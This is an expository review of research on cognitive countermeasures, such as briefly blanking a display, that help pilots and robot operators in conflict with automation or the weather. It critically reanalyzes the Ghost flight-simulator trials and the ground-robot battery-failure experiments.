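# Cognitive countermeasures for conflicts between operators and automation

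## Why operators come into conflict with automation and miss the warnings

An operator is in conflict with automation when the two work toward different goals, or when the operator is wrong about the state of the system, in a way that matters for safety or the mission. Pilots have such conflicts with autopilots, drivers with automated vehicles, and air traffic controllers with software that proposes solutions. Some operators fight what the machine does, while others miss the warning that would explain it or reject sound advice.

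Cognitive countermeasures are interface changes meant to free the operator's attention from one thing and move it to another. In the strict sense, the term covers only information removal, in which the interface briefly hides or fades the display the operator is fixated on and usually puts a message in the same place. Researchers in Toulouse tested the technique on pilots in the early 2000s and later on people driving robots remotely. Others have worked on the same problem with better alerts, better automation and training.

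Two airline accidents illustrate the problem. In July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided over southern Germany, near the Swiss border, after an onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller had called for opposite maneuvers. *GHOST*, a paper on countermeasures for pilots by Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, classes the accident as a conflict between automated systems and human operators. In 2009 Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic. According to the accident report, cited in *Momentary lapse of control* by Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues, the co-pilot kept putting the aircraft into a steep climb despite more than 70 audible warnings of a stall, the loss of lift that follows when the nose points too high.

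### A difference that matters

The definition of conflict used here goes back to Steve Easterbrook, a computer scientist who studied disagreements among people drawing up software requirements. In *Handling Conflict Between Domain Descriptions With Computer-Supported Negotiation*, Easterbrook (1991) defined conflict as any interference in one party's activities, needs or goals caused by another party's activities. He distinguished it from inconsistency, since two inconsistent descriptions do not always indicate a conflict. The GHOST paper quotes his shorter definition, that a conflict is "simply a difference that matters".

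Dehais and colleagues give an example from a landing. The pilot's plan calls for good visibility and the wing flaps at setting 2, but the aircraft is flying in poor visibility with the flaps at setting 3. Only the visibility is a conflict, because the landing depends on it. The pilot can still land with the flaps at 3, even if 2 is the preferred setting in the manual.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi put the same idea in terms of goals: a conflict exists when an agent cannot reach a goal that matters. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, prefer this notion to "human error". An observer can identify a conflict without first deciding who is right, whereas calling something an error requires a norm, and not every situation has a written one. Operators also adapt procedures, sometimes making them safer, and experts constantly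 make errors and correct most of them.

In some conflicts, the operator and the automation both try to control the same resource, such as the path of a vehicle. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, define authority over a resource as one agent's ability to control it to the detriment of another. They distinguish several levels of authority. An agent with only access can use the resource but must wait until the other releases it. An agent with the right of pre-emption can take the resource whenever it needs to, and an agent with a control guarantee cannot lose it. If operator and machine both hold the right of pre-emption, they can take control from each other indefinitely. An authority conflict arises, for instance, when a ground robot with a low battery turns for home while its operator is still using the joystick to try to read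 a target.

Other conflicts begin when the operator does not notice or understand a change of mode. A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how it responds, such as "climb" or "level off" in an autopilot. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, describe a case with the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed the function that would level the aircraft off there. Near the target, the autopilot automatically switched to a capture mode, which makes the leveling-off smooth, and the leveling function was no longer armed. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb. This canceled the capture mode too, so nothing remained to end the climb, and the aircraft flew past its target altitude. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although it had armed and the pilot's own later input had undone it. Researchers use the term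 "automation surprise" for moments when an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot at first explain.

Operators can also come into conflict with a system that only gives advice. On November 4, 2010, an engine of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed violently during the climb out of Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts that often sent them back to actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft more and more out of balance. Eventually they set the listed actions aside, looked for what still worked, and used that to plan a successful emergency landing. The alerting logic could not take the whole situation into account, so the crew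 was right to reject its advice, and a countermeasure that pressed them to comply would have been wrong.

### What a conflict does to attention

Tessier and Dehais describe authority conflicts as a vicious circle. The operator puts nearly all their attention into resolving the conflict and neglects other displays and alarms. The operator then understands the situation less well and is surprised again by the machine's next action, which deepens the conflict.

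Attentional tunneling means staying fixed on one display or task so long that important events elsewhere go unnoticed. Perseveration means continuing with a plan after the situation has made it wrong. In 1978 the crew of United Airlines flight 173 put off their landing to deal with a faulty landing-gear indicator, forgot to check the fuel and crashed near Portland. They did both, as often happens, but a pilot can also scan every instrument and still press on with a bad landing. Writers in this field do not always distinguish the two. The GHOST paper cites the BEA, the French air accident investigation office, for the claim that perseveration was responsible for more than 40 percent of casualties in civil air crashes. Tessier and Dehais give what looks like the same figure for attentional tunneling in light aircraft, so it is a poor guide to how common either failure is.

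Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible signal because attention is on something else, and inattentional deafness is the same failure with a sound. *Momentary lapse of control* gathers reports of missed visual signals among radiologists, anesthesiologists, drivers, police officers and pilots. When people miss a tone through inattention, the early electrical response of the auditory cortex is weaker than usual, so the failure seems to begin before the listener can judge what the tone means. When participants missed a sound in a brain-imaging experiment with a flying task, regions at the front of the brain were active, their links to the hearing areas weakened, and a visual area that processes motion was more active.

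Researchers usually attribute these conflicts and missed warnings to stress and load, the demand that current tasks place on the operator. Experimenters set load by making the tasks harder or more numerous, or measure it by questionnaire, performance or physiology. Dehais and colleagues propose that stress and load can temporarily impair the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory, planning and changing strategy. Dopamine and noradrenaline regulate the neurons there, and too little or too much of either reduces their firing. Under high arousal, the same substances strengthen deeper regions that drive fast, automatic responses, and the operator continues what was already under way. The prefrontal region also becomes less active under very low arousal, as in a long watch over a quiet screen. Dehais and colleagues suggest that motivation contributes too, because an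 interruption can feel like a loss, which raises arousal and focuses attention more strongly on finishing the task.

The evidence that busy people miss signals is much stronger than the evidence for this mechanism, and most of the remedies depend only on the fact that they miss them. In one of the experiments behind the mechanism, participants in a brain scanner decided whether to continue a simplified landing, while a financial incentive pushed them toward risky choices. Those who persisted most showed lower activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but this is a correlation in a laboratory task. Dehais and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and concede that studies of damage to the region give contradictory results on visual attention. They add that no study had defined the region's exact role in inattentional deafness.

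### The designers' paradox

*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) links missed alarms to interface design using a theory that the psychologist Michael Posner and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene published in 1994. As the paper summarizes it, selective attention depends on three networks in the brain. The alerting network sustains attention in response to a stimulus. The executive control network is involved in planning and decision making. The orienting network moves attention by disengaging it from its current object, shifting it, and re-engaging it with a new one.

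A conventional alarm, such as a flashing icon or a chime, shows operators where to direct their attention but does not help them disengage from their current task. Dehais and colleagues cite evidence that stress can impair the orienting network, and they interpret the missed alarms in earlier simulator flights as failures to disengage. They conclude that designers face a paradox, because alarms are supposed to rescue people from attentional tunneling, but people in that state neglect alarms. A louder alarm does not help an operator who cannot disengage, and further alarms may make matters worse because each one adds to the operator's load.

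Information removal briefly hides the display that holds the operator's attention, then shows the explanation where the operator is already looking. In effect, the interface disengages the operator's attention from the display and shifts it to the explanation. This interrupts the primary task, meaning the task the operator is busy with when the alert or intervention arrives. *Momentary lapse of control* therefore reserves the technique for cases where the operator must change strategy and warns against using it as an ordinary alert. It also predicts little effect on operators who know the risk and have decided to run it.

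The argument holds only if the alarm had no effect because the operator failed to disengage. Dehais and colleagues themselves divide the response to a warning into several steps. The operator has to perceive it, attend to it, understand it, judge whether it is valid, and then prepare and start the right action. A breakdown at any of these steps can look the same from outside. The 70 stall warnings on flight 447 could equally have failed because the co-pilot did not hear them, took them for false, or did not know what they called for. Blanking a display might help a pilot who did not hear the warning, but in the other two cases the pilot would need a warning they could believe and act on, or better preparation.

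### Surprise without a faulty mind

Automation can surprise operators even when they are paying attention. In July 2011 Onera, the French aerospace research laboratory, was flying an unmanned helicopter through a series of waypoints when it began to rain. The safety pilot took manual control to land it and unintentionally flew it over the first waypoint. The onboard software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of the plan, but the procedure on the ground did not, because it updated only under automatic control. When the rain stopped and the safety pilot handed control back, the helicopter set off for the second waypoint while everyone expected it to resume the first leg. Pizziol and colleagues report that the operators began to panic and that nobody in the test team, about a dozen people besides the pilots, interpreted the behavior correctly. It is unlikely that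 all of them had attentional tunneling at once, and the information they needed had not reached them.

Researchers who start from cases like this explain surprise in terms of sensemaking. People fit what they see into a frame, a working idea of what the system is doing, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. If a machine acts without a direct command and gives weak feedback, and its users only partly understand how it works, surprises will follow even when everyone is alert and competent. On this view, the fault lies in the coordination between people and machine rather than in one person's thinking.

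De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compare this sensemaking account with Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's model, which centers on the individual. That model covers complacency, which means checking an aid less than its reliability warrants, and automation bias, the habit of following an aid even when it is wrong. De Boer and Dekker derived opposing predictions from the two. If complacency is the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce trust, an alert or a colleague should usually reveal the problem, and pilots should blame too much trust and poor awareness of the situation. If sensemaking is the cause, trust need not fall, pilots should mostly notice the mismatch themselves, and gaps in knowledge of the system should be the main factor.

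De Boer and Dekker tested this with a questionnaire that 200 Dutch airline pilots filled in about their most recent surprise. Of the 180 who described one, 59 percent reported no change in their trust and 9 percent reported a marked loss of it. Of the 176 who answered the question about discovery, 89 percent had noticed the problem themselves, while an alerting system had warned 7 percent and the other pilot had told 5 percent. A system malfunction was named as a cause by 63 percent. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the data fit the sensemaking account on all three points.

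The third point is the weakest. De Boer and Dekker argue that airliner systems rarely break, so a pilot who reports a malfunction has probably misunderstood a system that was working as designed. That may well be right, but it is their interpretation of the pilots' answers, not something the pilots said. Their figures for the opposing causes also look too small beside the malfunction figure because they use a different base. The 12 percent for too much trust and 8 percent for poor awareness are shares of all 315 reasons the pilots gave, while the malfunction figure is a share of the 180 events. As shares of events, they come to 21 and 14 percent.

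The survey is also limited because pilots can report only the surprises they eventually noticed. In *Automation surprise*, the original report on the same survey, De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot had about three surprises per year and found that these rarely had serious consequences. The survey is therefore strong evidence against complacency as the usual explanation of surprise in routine flying. The questionnaire was not designed to detect attentional tunneling under heavy load, which is a different failure.

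Incident reports include more of the serious cases. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 files of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of reports by flight crews and others, and found 234 in which the automation had surprised airline pilots. In 64 percent of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when traffic is dense and controllers ask for the most changes. Only 10 of the 234 surprises were themselves unexpected mode changes, though this count records what surprised the crew, not what caused it. The MD-88 case would probably have been recorded as an altitude deviation.

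Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 of the cases. Pilots' own errors in operating the automation accounted for 66 percent of these. Just over half of those errors happened while the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control, typically by reprogramming the flight path in a hurry, and another fifth while they were coping with an equipment problem. Only 28 percent of the errors occurred without either demand, which weakens the case that the trouble lies with the individual. The flight automation or another technical system triggered 24 percent of the 213 surprises, so not every reported malfunction is a misunderstanding, although Trippe and Mauro could seldom verify the pilots' diagnosis.

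The two data sets differ on who notices the problem. No pilot in the Dutch survey credited a controller with noticing it. In the incident reports, controllers noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20 percent of all cases, and they noticed it first in 63 percent of course deviations. Part of the gap must come from the selection of cases, since pilots have good reason to report a deviation that a controller has seen. Even so, the gap suggests that pilots asked about surprises in general underestimate how often someone else had to tell them.

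### What each account implies for the remedy

If operators miss warnings because they cannot disengage, the remedy has to act on the display at the moment of failure, and ideally a system would detect when the operator has stopped taking in signals. If operators are complacent, they need to experience the aid failing. If the sensemaking account is right, the remedies are changes to the machine and its feedback, and training with ambiguous and contradictory cues. Trippe and Mauro doubt that any single measure would be enough. They want pilots to learn what each mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it will do when it reaches a target. They also want displays that show the predicted flight path and arrival procedures with fewer late changes.

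These accounts are compatible because they apply to different failures. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, a formal analysis of autopilot modes, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) distinguish "hidden" mode changes, which produce no feedback, from "unseen" ones, whose feedback the pilot misses. Hidden changes require a design fix, because an operator cannot notice a signal that does not exist. When a change is unseen, a better alert or a briefly blanked display may help the operator notice the feedback.

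Several of the experiments use a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person triggers what a finished system would do by itself. They can show whether a countermeasure works when it comes at the right moment, and leave open whether a machine could find that moment. Researchers have tested five kinds of remedy:

- removing information for a moment, so that the operator lets go of it;
- redesigning alerts so that they get through to a busy person;
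- repairing the logic of the automation and the feedback it gives;
- fitting advice to the way its user solves problems, or explaining it;
- training operators with failures and surprises before they meet them at work.

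## Blanking an instrument for pilots who persist in a dangerous landing

Frédéric Dehais, Catherine Tessier and Laurent Chaudron of Onera ran the first trial of information removal in December 2002, on pilots in a flight simulator who were trying to land at an airfield hidden by fog. They called the project Ghost and reported the trial in the GHOST paper of 2003. Dehais's doctoral thesis, *Modélisation des conflits dans l'activité de pilotage* (2004), describes the same tests at greater length. The two accounts differ on several pilots, and the thesis contains details that weaken the paper's conclusions.

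### Telling a conflict from a harmless difference

Ghost tracks what the pilot is doing, checks for conflicts, and sends a countermeasure when it finds a conflict. For the tracking, Dehais and colleagues recorded the flight parameters once a second and translated the numbers into short statements such as "gear down". They set the thresholds in interviews with each pilot. For example, a pilot who had to fly at 2,500 feet chose the band around that altitude in which he felt safe. The software recorded the altitude as true inside that band and false outside it.

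The software then compared these observations with a model of the mission. The model contains goals, plans and crucial conditions. A plan lists everything that ought to hold while the pilot pursues a goal, and a crucial condition is one the goal cannot do without. A conflict is a set of statements that do not hold together and that touches at least one crucial condition. The landing example from the previous section, with the wrong flap setting and the lost visibility, looks like this 1,500 seconds into the flight:

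| Condition | Plan for landing | Observed | Crucial? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 116 MHz | 116 MHz | No | Consistent |
| Course | Correct | Correct | No | Consistent |
| Landing gear | Down | Down | No | Consistent |
| Flaps | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | No | Inconsistent but harmless |
| Visibility | Good | Bad | Yes | Conflict |

The software makes two passes, one for inconsistencies and one for conflicts, although a single pass could have found the conflicts. Dehais wanted to keep the harmless inconsistencies on record because some become conflicts in a later phase of the flight, and because they show how pilots cope with inconsistencies. If the list of crucial conditions is incomplete, the software treats a real conflict as harmless. Dehais proposed interviewing pilots after the event to fill the gaps.

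He had tested the detector earlier on ten pilots, who flew a simulated mission that required refueling. It found a conflict in two of the flights. Both pilots confirmed it in the debriefing, while the other eight completed the mission and reported no conflict. One of the two believed that waypoint 5 was the refueling area, although his map put it at waypoint 6. When the fuel level did not rise, he concluded that he had missed the waypoint and kept flying back to it until he ran out of fuel. The other pilot kept circling his refueling point because he was too close to reach it directly in an aircraft with a wide turning circle.

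Both pilots had the information they needed on board. Dehais doubted that workload explained their behavior, since neither seemed too busy to look down and find it. He thought it more likely that fear of running out of fuel had fixed their attention.

### Fog over Francazal

In the countermeasure trial, pilots used a joystick and keyboard to fly a twin-engine Cessna in an open-source flight simulator with a projected view. To hide the real purpose, the experimenter told them he was collecting data for software that recognizes pilots' intentions. Most of them had to take off from Toulouse-Blagnac airport, pass three waypoints and land at Francazal, another airfield in Toulouse. In one scenario, fog hid the runway until it was too late to land. In another, the pilot could see the runway from far away but lost sight of it on the approach.

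The pilots could use a radio beacon to find Francazal but could not land there on instruments, so the right decision was to return to Blagnac. The instructions allowed them to ask for a diversion. Nobody measured the pilots' workload, but any workload came from the fog, the navigation and the unfamiliar controls.

The fog also made it easier for the experimenters to predict where the pilots would look. Without a view outside, the pilots relied on the horizontal situation indicator, a dial that shows the route to follow and any deviation from it. In the GHOST paper's description of the countermeasure, this dial disappears for a few seconds and is replaced by two short messages in turn, "Landing is dangerous" and "look at central display". The central display then explains the problem and offers an alternative with the message "Low visibility on Francazal, fly back to Blagnac". Dehais and colleagues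 wanted the disappearance to jolt the pilot's attention, the first message to counter the wish to land with the danger of a crash, and the last message to offer a way out.

The trial was a Wizard of Oz experiment. A hidden experimenter followed the aircraft on a map, created the fog, and decided when to intervene and what to write. The conflict detector gave him information but did not trigger anything itself.

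According to the paper, seven pilots flew without countermeasures and none of them turned back. Pilots 1 and 2 circled Francazal three times and crashed. The other five circled once, after which two crashed and three made what the paper calls a "chance landing" when the runway appeared between two banks of fog. All seven later admitted that their decision had been wrong and dangerous.

Twelve pilots received countermeasures, and nine flew back to Blagnac. Eight of the nine had circled the airfield twice before the experimenter intervened, and the ninth had circled it three times. Of the three who persisted, Pilots 8 and 19 crashed and Pilot 16 landed by luck. Pilot 19 had already made five circuits.

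The thesis includes one more pilot in the countermeasure group, who also turned back. In the comparison group, Pilot 7 crashed in the paper but returned to Blagnac unaided in the thesis. Dehais does not explain the change, and he still mentions three lucky landings in the text but lists two in the table.

| Outcome | Paper, without | Paper, with | Thesis, without | Thesis, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
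| Returned to Blagnac | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Landed by luck | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Crashed | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 12 | 7 | 13 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the pilots at least this unevenly. In the paper's figures, nine of 19 pilots turned back, all of them in the countermeasure group. Nine pilots can be chosen from 19 in 92,378 ways, and in 220 of these all nine are in the countermeasure group. In another 66, the nine include all seven pilots in the comparison group, which is even less likely, so the two-sided test counts these too. The two-sided probability is therefore 286 in 92,378, or about 0.003. The thesis figures give about 0.017. Chance is an unlikely explanation with either set of figures, but the groups differed in more than the blanked dial.

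### What made the pilots turn back

The timing favored the countermeasure, because every pilot who received one had already circled Francazal at least twice, while most of the comparison group in the paper had crashed or landed after one circuit and had no further chance to turn back. Counting only the pilots who made a second circuit is fairer. In the paper, none of the two remaining comparison pilots turned back, against 9 of the 12 who received a countermeasure, a difference that chance would produce about 11% of the time. In the thesis, the figures are none of four and 10 of 13, which chance would produce about 1.5% of the time. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains how the pilots were divided into the two groups.

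Experience is a less likely explanation. The thesis lists each pilot's flying hours, which ranged from 5 to 3,500. The median was 1,000 in the comparison group and 115 in the countermeasure group, so any benefit of experience should have favored the comparison group. Experience also gave little protection. Two air force pilots with 2,500 and 3,000 hours, flying without countermeasures, persisted with the landing, and one crashed while the other landed by luck.

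It is much harder to say which part of the countermeasure worked. The paper describes a dial that disappears for a few seconds, but the thesis reports that 13 of the 14 pilots who received countermeasures, including one in a separate engine-failure scenario, saw the dial blink. It vanished three times for 0.3 seconds each, reappearing for 0.3 seconds in between, and the pilot could read the message only while the dial was gone.

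The fourteenth pilot, a student with five hours of real flying and considerable simulator practice, lost the dial for 30 seconds and received no message. He took this for an instrument failure, climbed and planned a route out of the fog. In the debriefing he said that he could no longer find Francazal without the dial, and that landing in the fog was too dangerous anyway. Because he needed the dial to continue, his case does not show that briefly blanking an instrument frees a pilot's attention.

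The wording of the messages mattered. Five pilots first received "Don't land" or "Landing impossible", and none changed course. A few seconds later, the experimenter sent "Return to Blagnac" to the same place on the panel, and all five obeyed. In the debriefing, they said they had taken the first message for a bug in the simulator or had not noticed it. So half of the ten successes in the thesis are pilots who had not responded to a first countermeasure. Two others received "Go around", the standard command for breaking off a landing, and reacted almost at once.

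An experienced pilot told Dehais that someone who is lost needs positive solutions, and that "non-solutions" are no use. Dehais thought this might also explain why pilots ignore audible alarms, since a chime contains no instructions. This explanation is simpler than one based on a failure to disengage attention. If it is right, messages should be improved whether or not the instrument is blanked. But the trial cannot isolate the effect of wording, because these five pilots always saw the negative message first. The second message may have succeeded partly because it was a repeat.

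Obedience may have contributed too. Dehais recalls Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed an experimenter's orders against their own moral judgment, and suggests that his pilots persisted partly because he had asked them to land at Francazal. If so, "Return to Blagnac" may have worked as a new order that released them from his original request. An airline crew under pressure to reach its destination might not react the same way.

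The comparison group received no equivalent advice by conventional means, so the trial compared a blinking dial combined with a useful message against no help at all. It therefore cannot support the paper's claim that removing information works better than adding it. Dehais called the tests preliminary and proposed repeating them with four groups: removal alone, removal with a relevant message, removal with an irrelevant message, and no countermeasure. This would show whether removal works without a message. Testing whether a good message works without removal would require a fifth group that received only the message.

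### The pilots who persisted, and the cost to the others

The three pilots who persisted seem to have had different reasons. According to the paper, Pilots 8 and 16 knew that they were flying badly and wanted to test the simulator. In the thesis, only Pilot 16 gives this reason, while Pilot 8 admits seeing the countermeasures but offers no real justification. Pilot 16 persisted knowingly, and Dehais and colleagues later expected the technique to fail in such cases. However, taking such a risk is easier in a simulator than in a real aircraft.

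Pilot 19, the more troubling case, was obsessed with landing, became more stressed with every circuit, and noticed none of the countermeasures. The researchers inferred that perseveration becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. One case is not enough to establish that, but it does show that a pilot can miss a message placed where he is supposed to be looking. The study had no eye tracker, so nobody could check whether he was looking at the dial.

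Dehais observed that pilots reacted to the countermeasures by climbing first, then assessing the situation and heading for Blagnac. They said that the disappearing dial had not caused them stress. Neither account covers how precisely they held course or altitude while the dial blinked, so the evidence that blanking is harmless comes from observation and debriefings. One air force pilot liked the blinking but wondered whether it could be dangerous. Another said that the countermeasures had helped him but that he had felt "violated" by them, because the decision belonged to the human, not the system.

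The experimenter also used blinking messages to point out ordinary slips, such as forgetting to raise the landing gear. The thesis lists ten such slips by eight pilots, who corrected all of them after an average of two series of three blinks. The paper reports that pilots found these alerts more effective and less stressful than conventional alarms. But according to the thesis, none of those questioned remembered a countermeasure helping them correct a slip. Dehais took this as a sign that the alerts were unobtrusive, but it also weakens the evidence for the reported preference.

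Only two pilots flew the engine-failure scenario, and neither noticed the failure without help. The one who received a message about it made an emergency landing at the nearest airfield, while the other flew on and crashed.

### From the weather to the autopilot

The conflict at Francazal was between the pilot's goal and the weather, and did not involve automation. In *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, Dehais, Goudou and colleagues (2005) argued for extending the technique to conflicts with automation. They expected any conflict in the cockpit to narrow a crew's attention in the same way, whether it involved the weather, a colleague or a machine. They saw autopilots as a likely source of such conflicts because an autopilot can change mode or disconnect on its own, communicates poorly with the crew, and does not always make clear who controls what.

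They described three incidents:

- An autopilot disconnected after the aircraft had flown too fast. The audible overspeed warning took priority over the sound that signals a disconnection. The crew dealt with the speed and did not notice that nobody was controlling the flight path.
- During an approach, 1,200 feet above the ground, one of the pilots selected a new waypoint. This took the autopilot out of its approach mode. The crew did not notice immediately, and the aircraft leveled off at about 400 feet.
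- An autopilot was following the descent path to the runway when the aircraft came close to its speed limit as the flaps extended. The autopilot abandoned the descent and climbed toward an altitude that the crew had set for a possible go-around, while the crew was trying to land.

A message on the display the pilots were watching might have helped in each case. But the first incident depended partly on a rule about which sound takes priority, which designers could change. The other two depended on mode logic that the crews had not anticipated. Those crews lacked an explanation, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that they were unable to stop looking at something. The incidents therefore give more support to explaining the machine's behavior than to hiding a display.

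The 2005 paper also proposed replacing the hidden experimenter with software. The software would use Petri nets, a formal notation for states and the events that change them, to predict the states that the aircraft, the autopilot and the crew's settings could reach. If the observed state matched none of the predictions, it would report a conflict and trigger a countermeasure.

Suppose a jet stream pushes a climbing aircraft past its speed limit and the autopilot disconnects. By the time the crew slows down and re-engages the autopilot, the aircraft has passed its target altitude. The autopilot now holds a constant rate of climb, so the aircraft will keep climbing indefinitely. The prediction was based on the autopilot being in its climb mode, so the software would detect the mismatch. Dehais and colleagues had not yet tried this with pilots, but they planned tests in an Airbus simulator at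 Supaero, the aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, using an eye tracker to determine which display should show the message.

### Airbus's interest and the missing cockpit

By 2009 Ghost had become an Airbus research program. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* (Dehais, Tessier and colleagues, 2009), coauthored by Florence Reuzeau of Airbus, described the program and reported two preliminary experiments. The same group's later work makes little use of these experiments as evidence that blanking a display helps. Dehais and colleagues' 2011 paper on robot operators cites the 2009 work to show that people in a conflict neglect alarms. Their 2019 review of the field names two successful tests of information removal, the 2002 trial with pilots and a later one with unmanned vehicles. The Airbus-backed experiments thus seem to have contributed more evidence about missed alarms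 than about the benefits of blanking a display.

The technique was still a research idea in 2015. AIN's *Researchers Study Future, Safer Flight Decks* (2015), a trade-press report on the Toulouse laboratory, listed it among several options, including an alarm that calls the pilot by first name. Flight computers might activate the technique when a pilot failed to react to an alarm. According to the report, flight decks at the time could not help crews in this state.

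Ten years later, *Mind in the cockpit* (Berlioux, 2025) described displays that simplify themselves when a pilot is overloaded, again as work coming out of the laboratory. Berlioux works for AXA XL, part of the insurance group that funds Dehais's research, and had good reason to mention a product. Dassault Aviation has also worked with the Toulouse school on future flight decks (Dubois, *Cognitive Activity Assessment Key In Future Cockpit Designs*). None of these accounts mentions an aircraft in service that blanks an instrument to break a pilot's fixation.

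A cockpit version would also have to allow for countermeasures triggered by mistake. Dehais intended countermeasures as a last resort, after the software had found a conflict and ordinary alarms had failed. He hoped that a mistaken one would not disturb the pilot much, since it only gives advice. The Ghost trial did not test this, because the experimenter had created the fog and knew that the pilots should turn back. An automatic system could blank the course indicator of a pilot who was flying correctly in fog and needed the instrument.

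## Taking the video away from the operator of a robot

The pilots in the Ghost trial were in conflict with the weather, but in an experiment published in 2011, Dehais and colleagues tried information removal on people in conflict with a machine. The machine was a ground robot that headed home while its operator was still using it to read a target. They reported assigning the volunteers to two groups at random. They also recorded heart rate and used an eye tracker, which the Ghost trial had lacked.

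The 23 volunteers were staff of Onera and of ISAE, an aerospace institute in Toulouse. They sat in a closed room and drove a real robot outdoors, which they could see only through its camera. Its panoramic video filled the upper part of the screen. Around and below the video, the screen showed the current stage of the mission, a map, a message panel, the status of the battery and sensors, and a mode indicator. In supervised mode, the robot drove itself between waypoints. Any movement of the joystick overrode this, and the robot resumed driving itself as soon as the operator let go.

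The mission lasted about four minutes and had four segments:

1. The robot drove itself to the search area.
2. It scanned the area for the target, a black metal panel with red stripes.
3. A message asked the operator to take over and compare the words on the two sides of the panel, which were "OK" on the front and "KO" on the back. The operator had to bring the camera within 1.5 meters to read them.
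4. While the operator was doing this, the robot received a low-battery signal, switched to supervised mode and set off for its base.

A hidden experimenter sent the signal by hand, because participants drove at different speeds and reached the target at different times. Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012), in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, call this person a Wizard of Oz.

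Before the mission, participants practiced driving for 20 minutes in both modes. The experimenters also taught them how to recognize on the screen and respond to four possible faults: a low battery, a lost communication link, a lost GPS signal and a failed ultrasound sensor. If the battery ran low, participants were to let the robot return to base immediately. Every participant practiced each fault once, and the experimenters then checked that they had understood. Anyone who later kept driving despite a low battery is therefore unlikely to have done so because they didn't know the rule.

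### Seven seconds

Three things changed on the screen when the battery ran low. The battery icon turned from green to orange, with the words "Low battery" below it. The mode indicator flashed "Supervised" twice. The mission panel changed from "Search target" to "Back to base". All three changes were silent and outside the video, and the 12 people in the control group received no other cues.

The 11 people in the other group also received a countermeasure, starting at the same moment. The video disappeared for one second, and then an explanation replaced it for three seconds. Tessier and Dehais quote the explanation as "Battery failure, robot returning to base". The video then came back with the explanation on top of it, and the text disappeared three seconds later. The robot stood still for all seven seconds.

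Eight of the 12 control participants kept trying to read the target. The robot's behavior surprised them, but they said afterward that they had noticed none of the three changes. The other four noticed the fault quickly and let the robot go. All 11 participants in the countermeasure group noticed the fault, and 10 let the robot go. The other participant kept driving until the experiment ended 50 seconds later, believing that the battery would last.

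Fisher's exact test gives these counts a two-sided probability of about 0.009, so chance is a poor explanation.

The result is less certain than it looks from that figure, because the published counts differ. Tessier and Dehais reported in 2012 that nine of the 11 gave control back to the robot and two knowingly persisted, which makes the probability 0.036. Dehais and colleagues also excluded a twelfth member of the countermeasure group because of a technical problem with the eye tracker, and they do not report whether he let the robot go. If he persisted, the probability is 0.036 with the 2011 count and 0.10 with the 2012 count. The difference between the groups is large in every case, but the groups are so small that one or two people's decisions matter to the result.

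### A companion study with mostly the same people

In 2012, Dehais and colleagues published a study with the same robot, screen, training and battery failure but no countermeasure. Nine of 13 participants persisted, and all nine said they had noticed neither the fault nor the changes on the screen. Eye-tracking data supported their accounts, as none of the nine looked at the battery status during the conflict, while the four who let the robot go each looked at it at least once.

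This appears to replicate the control group's result, but most of the participants were probably the same. Neither paper mentions an overlap, but adding one 23-year-old to the 12 controls from the 2011 paper gives the mean age reported in 2012 and almost exactly the same spread of ages. This extra person would have to be someone who persisted, since four participants let the robot go in each study. To match the other averages, they would have looked at three areas of the screen and spent 94 percent of the time on the video, which is typical of someone who persisted. Their heart rate would have been 26 beats a minute above its resting level, which is high but possible. Only the spread in years of schooling does not fit.

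If the samples do overlap in this way, the finding that about two-thirds of operators persist without help comes from 13 people, not 25. Regis and colleagues' paper adds no one to that count because it reanalyzes the eye movements of the 23 participants from 2011.

The overlap also raises the question of whether people were assigned to the groups at random. Tessier and Dehais describe the test of the countermeasure as a "second experiment", which followed the one with 13 people. If the countermeasure group came later, the experimenters could not have assigned people to the two groups at random. The recruitment details also suggest that they didn't. All 13 participants in the 2012 paper worked at ISAE, while those in the 2011 paper came from ISAE and Onera. If the controls were all from ISAE, everyone from Onera must have been in the countermeasure group. People who took part later might also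 have heard about the battery failure from colleagues. The papers contain no evidence of this, but random assignment would have made it much less of a concern.

The 2012 paper also gives a hint about who is likely to persist. In each of the first three segments, the four participants who let the robot go spent less time on the video and looked at more of the other displays than the nine who persisted. Their heart rates were also lower in the second and third segments. Dehais and colleagues connect these scanning patterns with earlier research by Lisa Thomas and Christopher Wickens, who found that pilots who scanned more displays, and did so more often, were better at detecting unexpected events.

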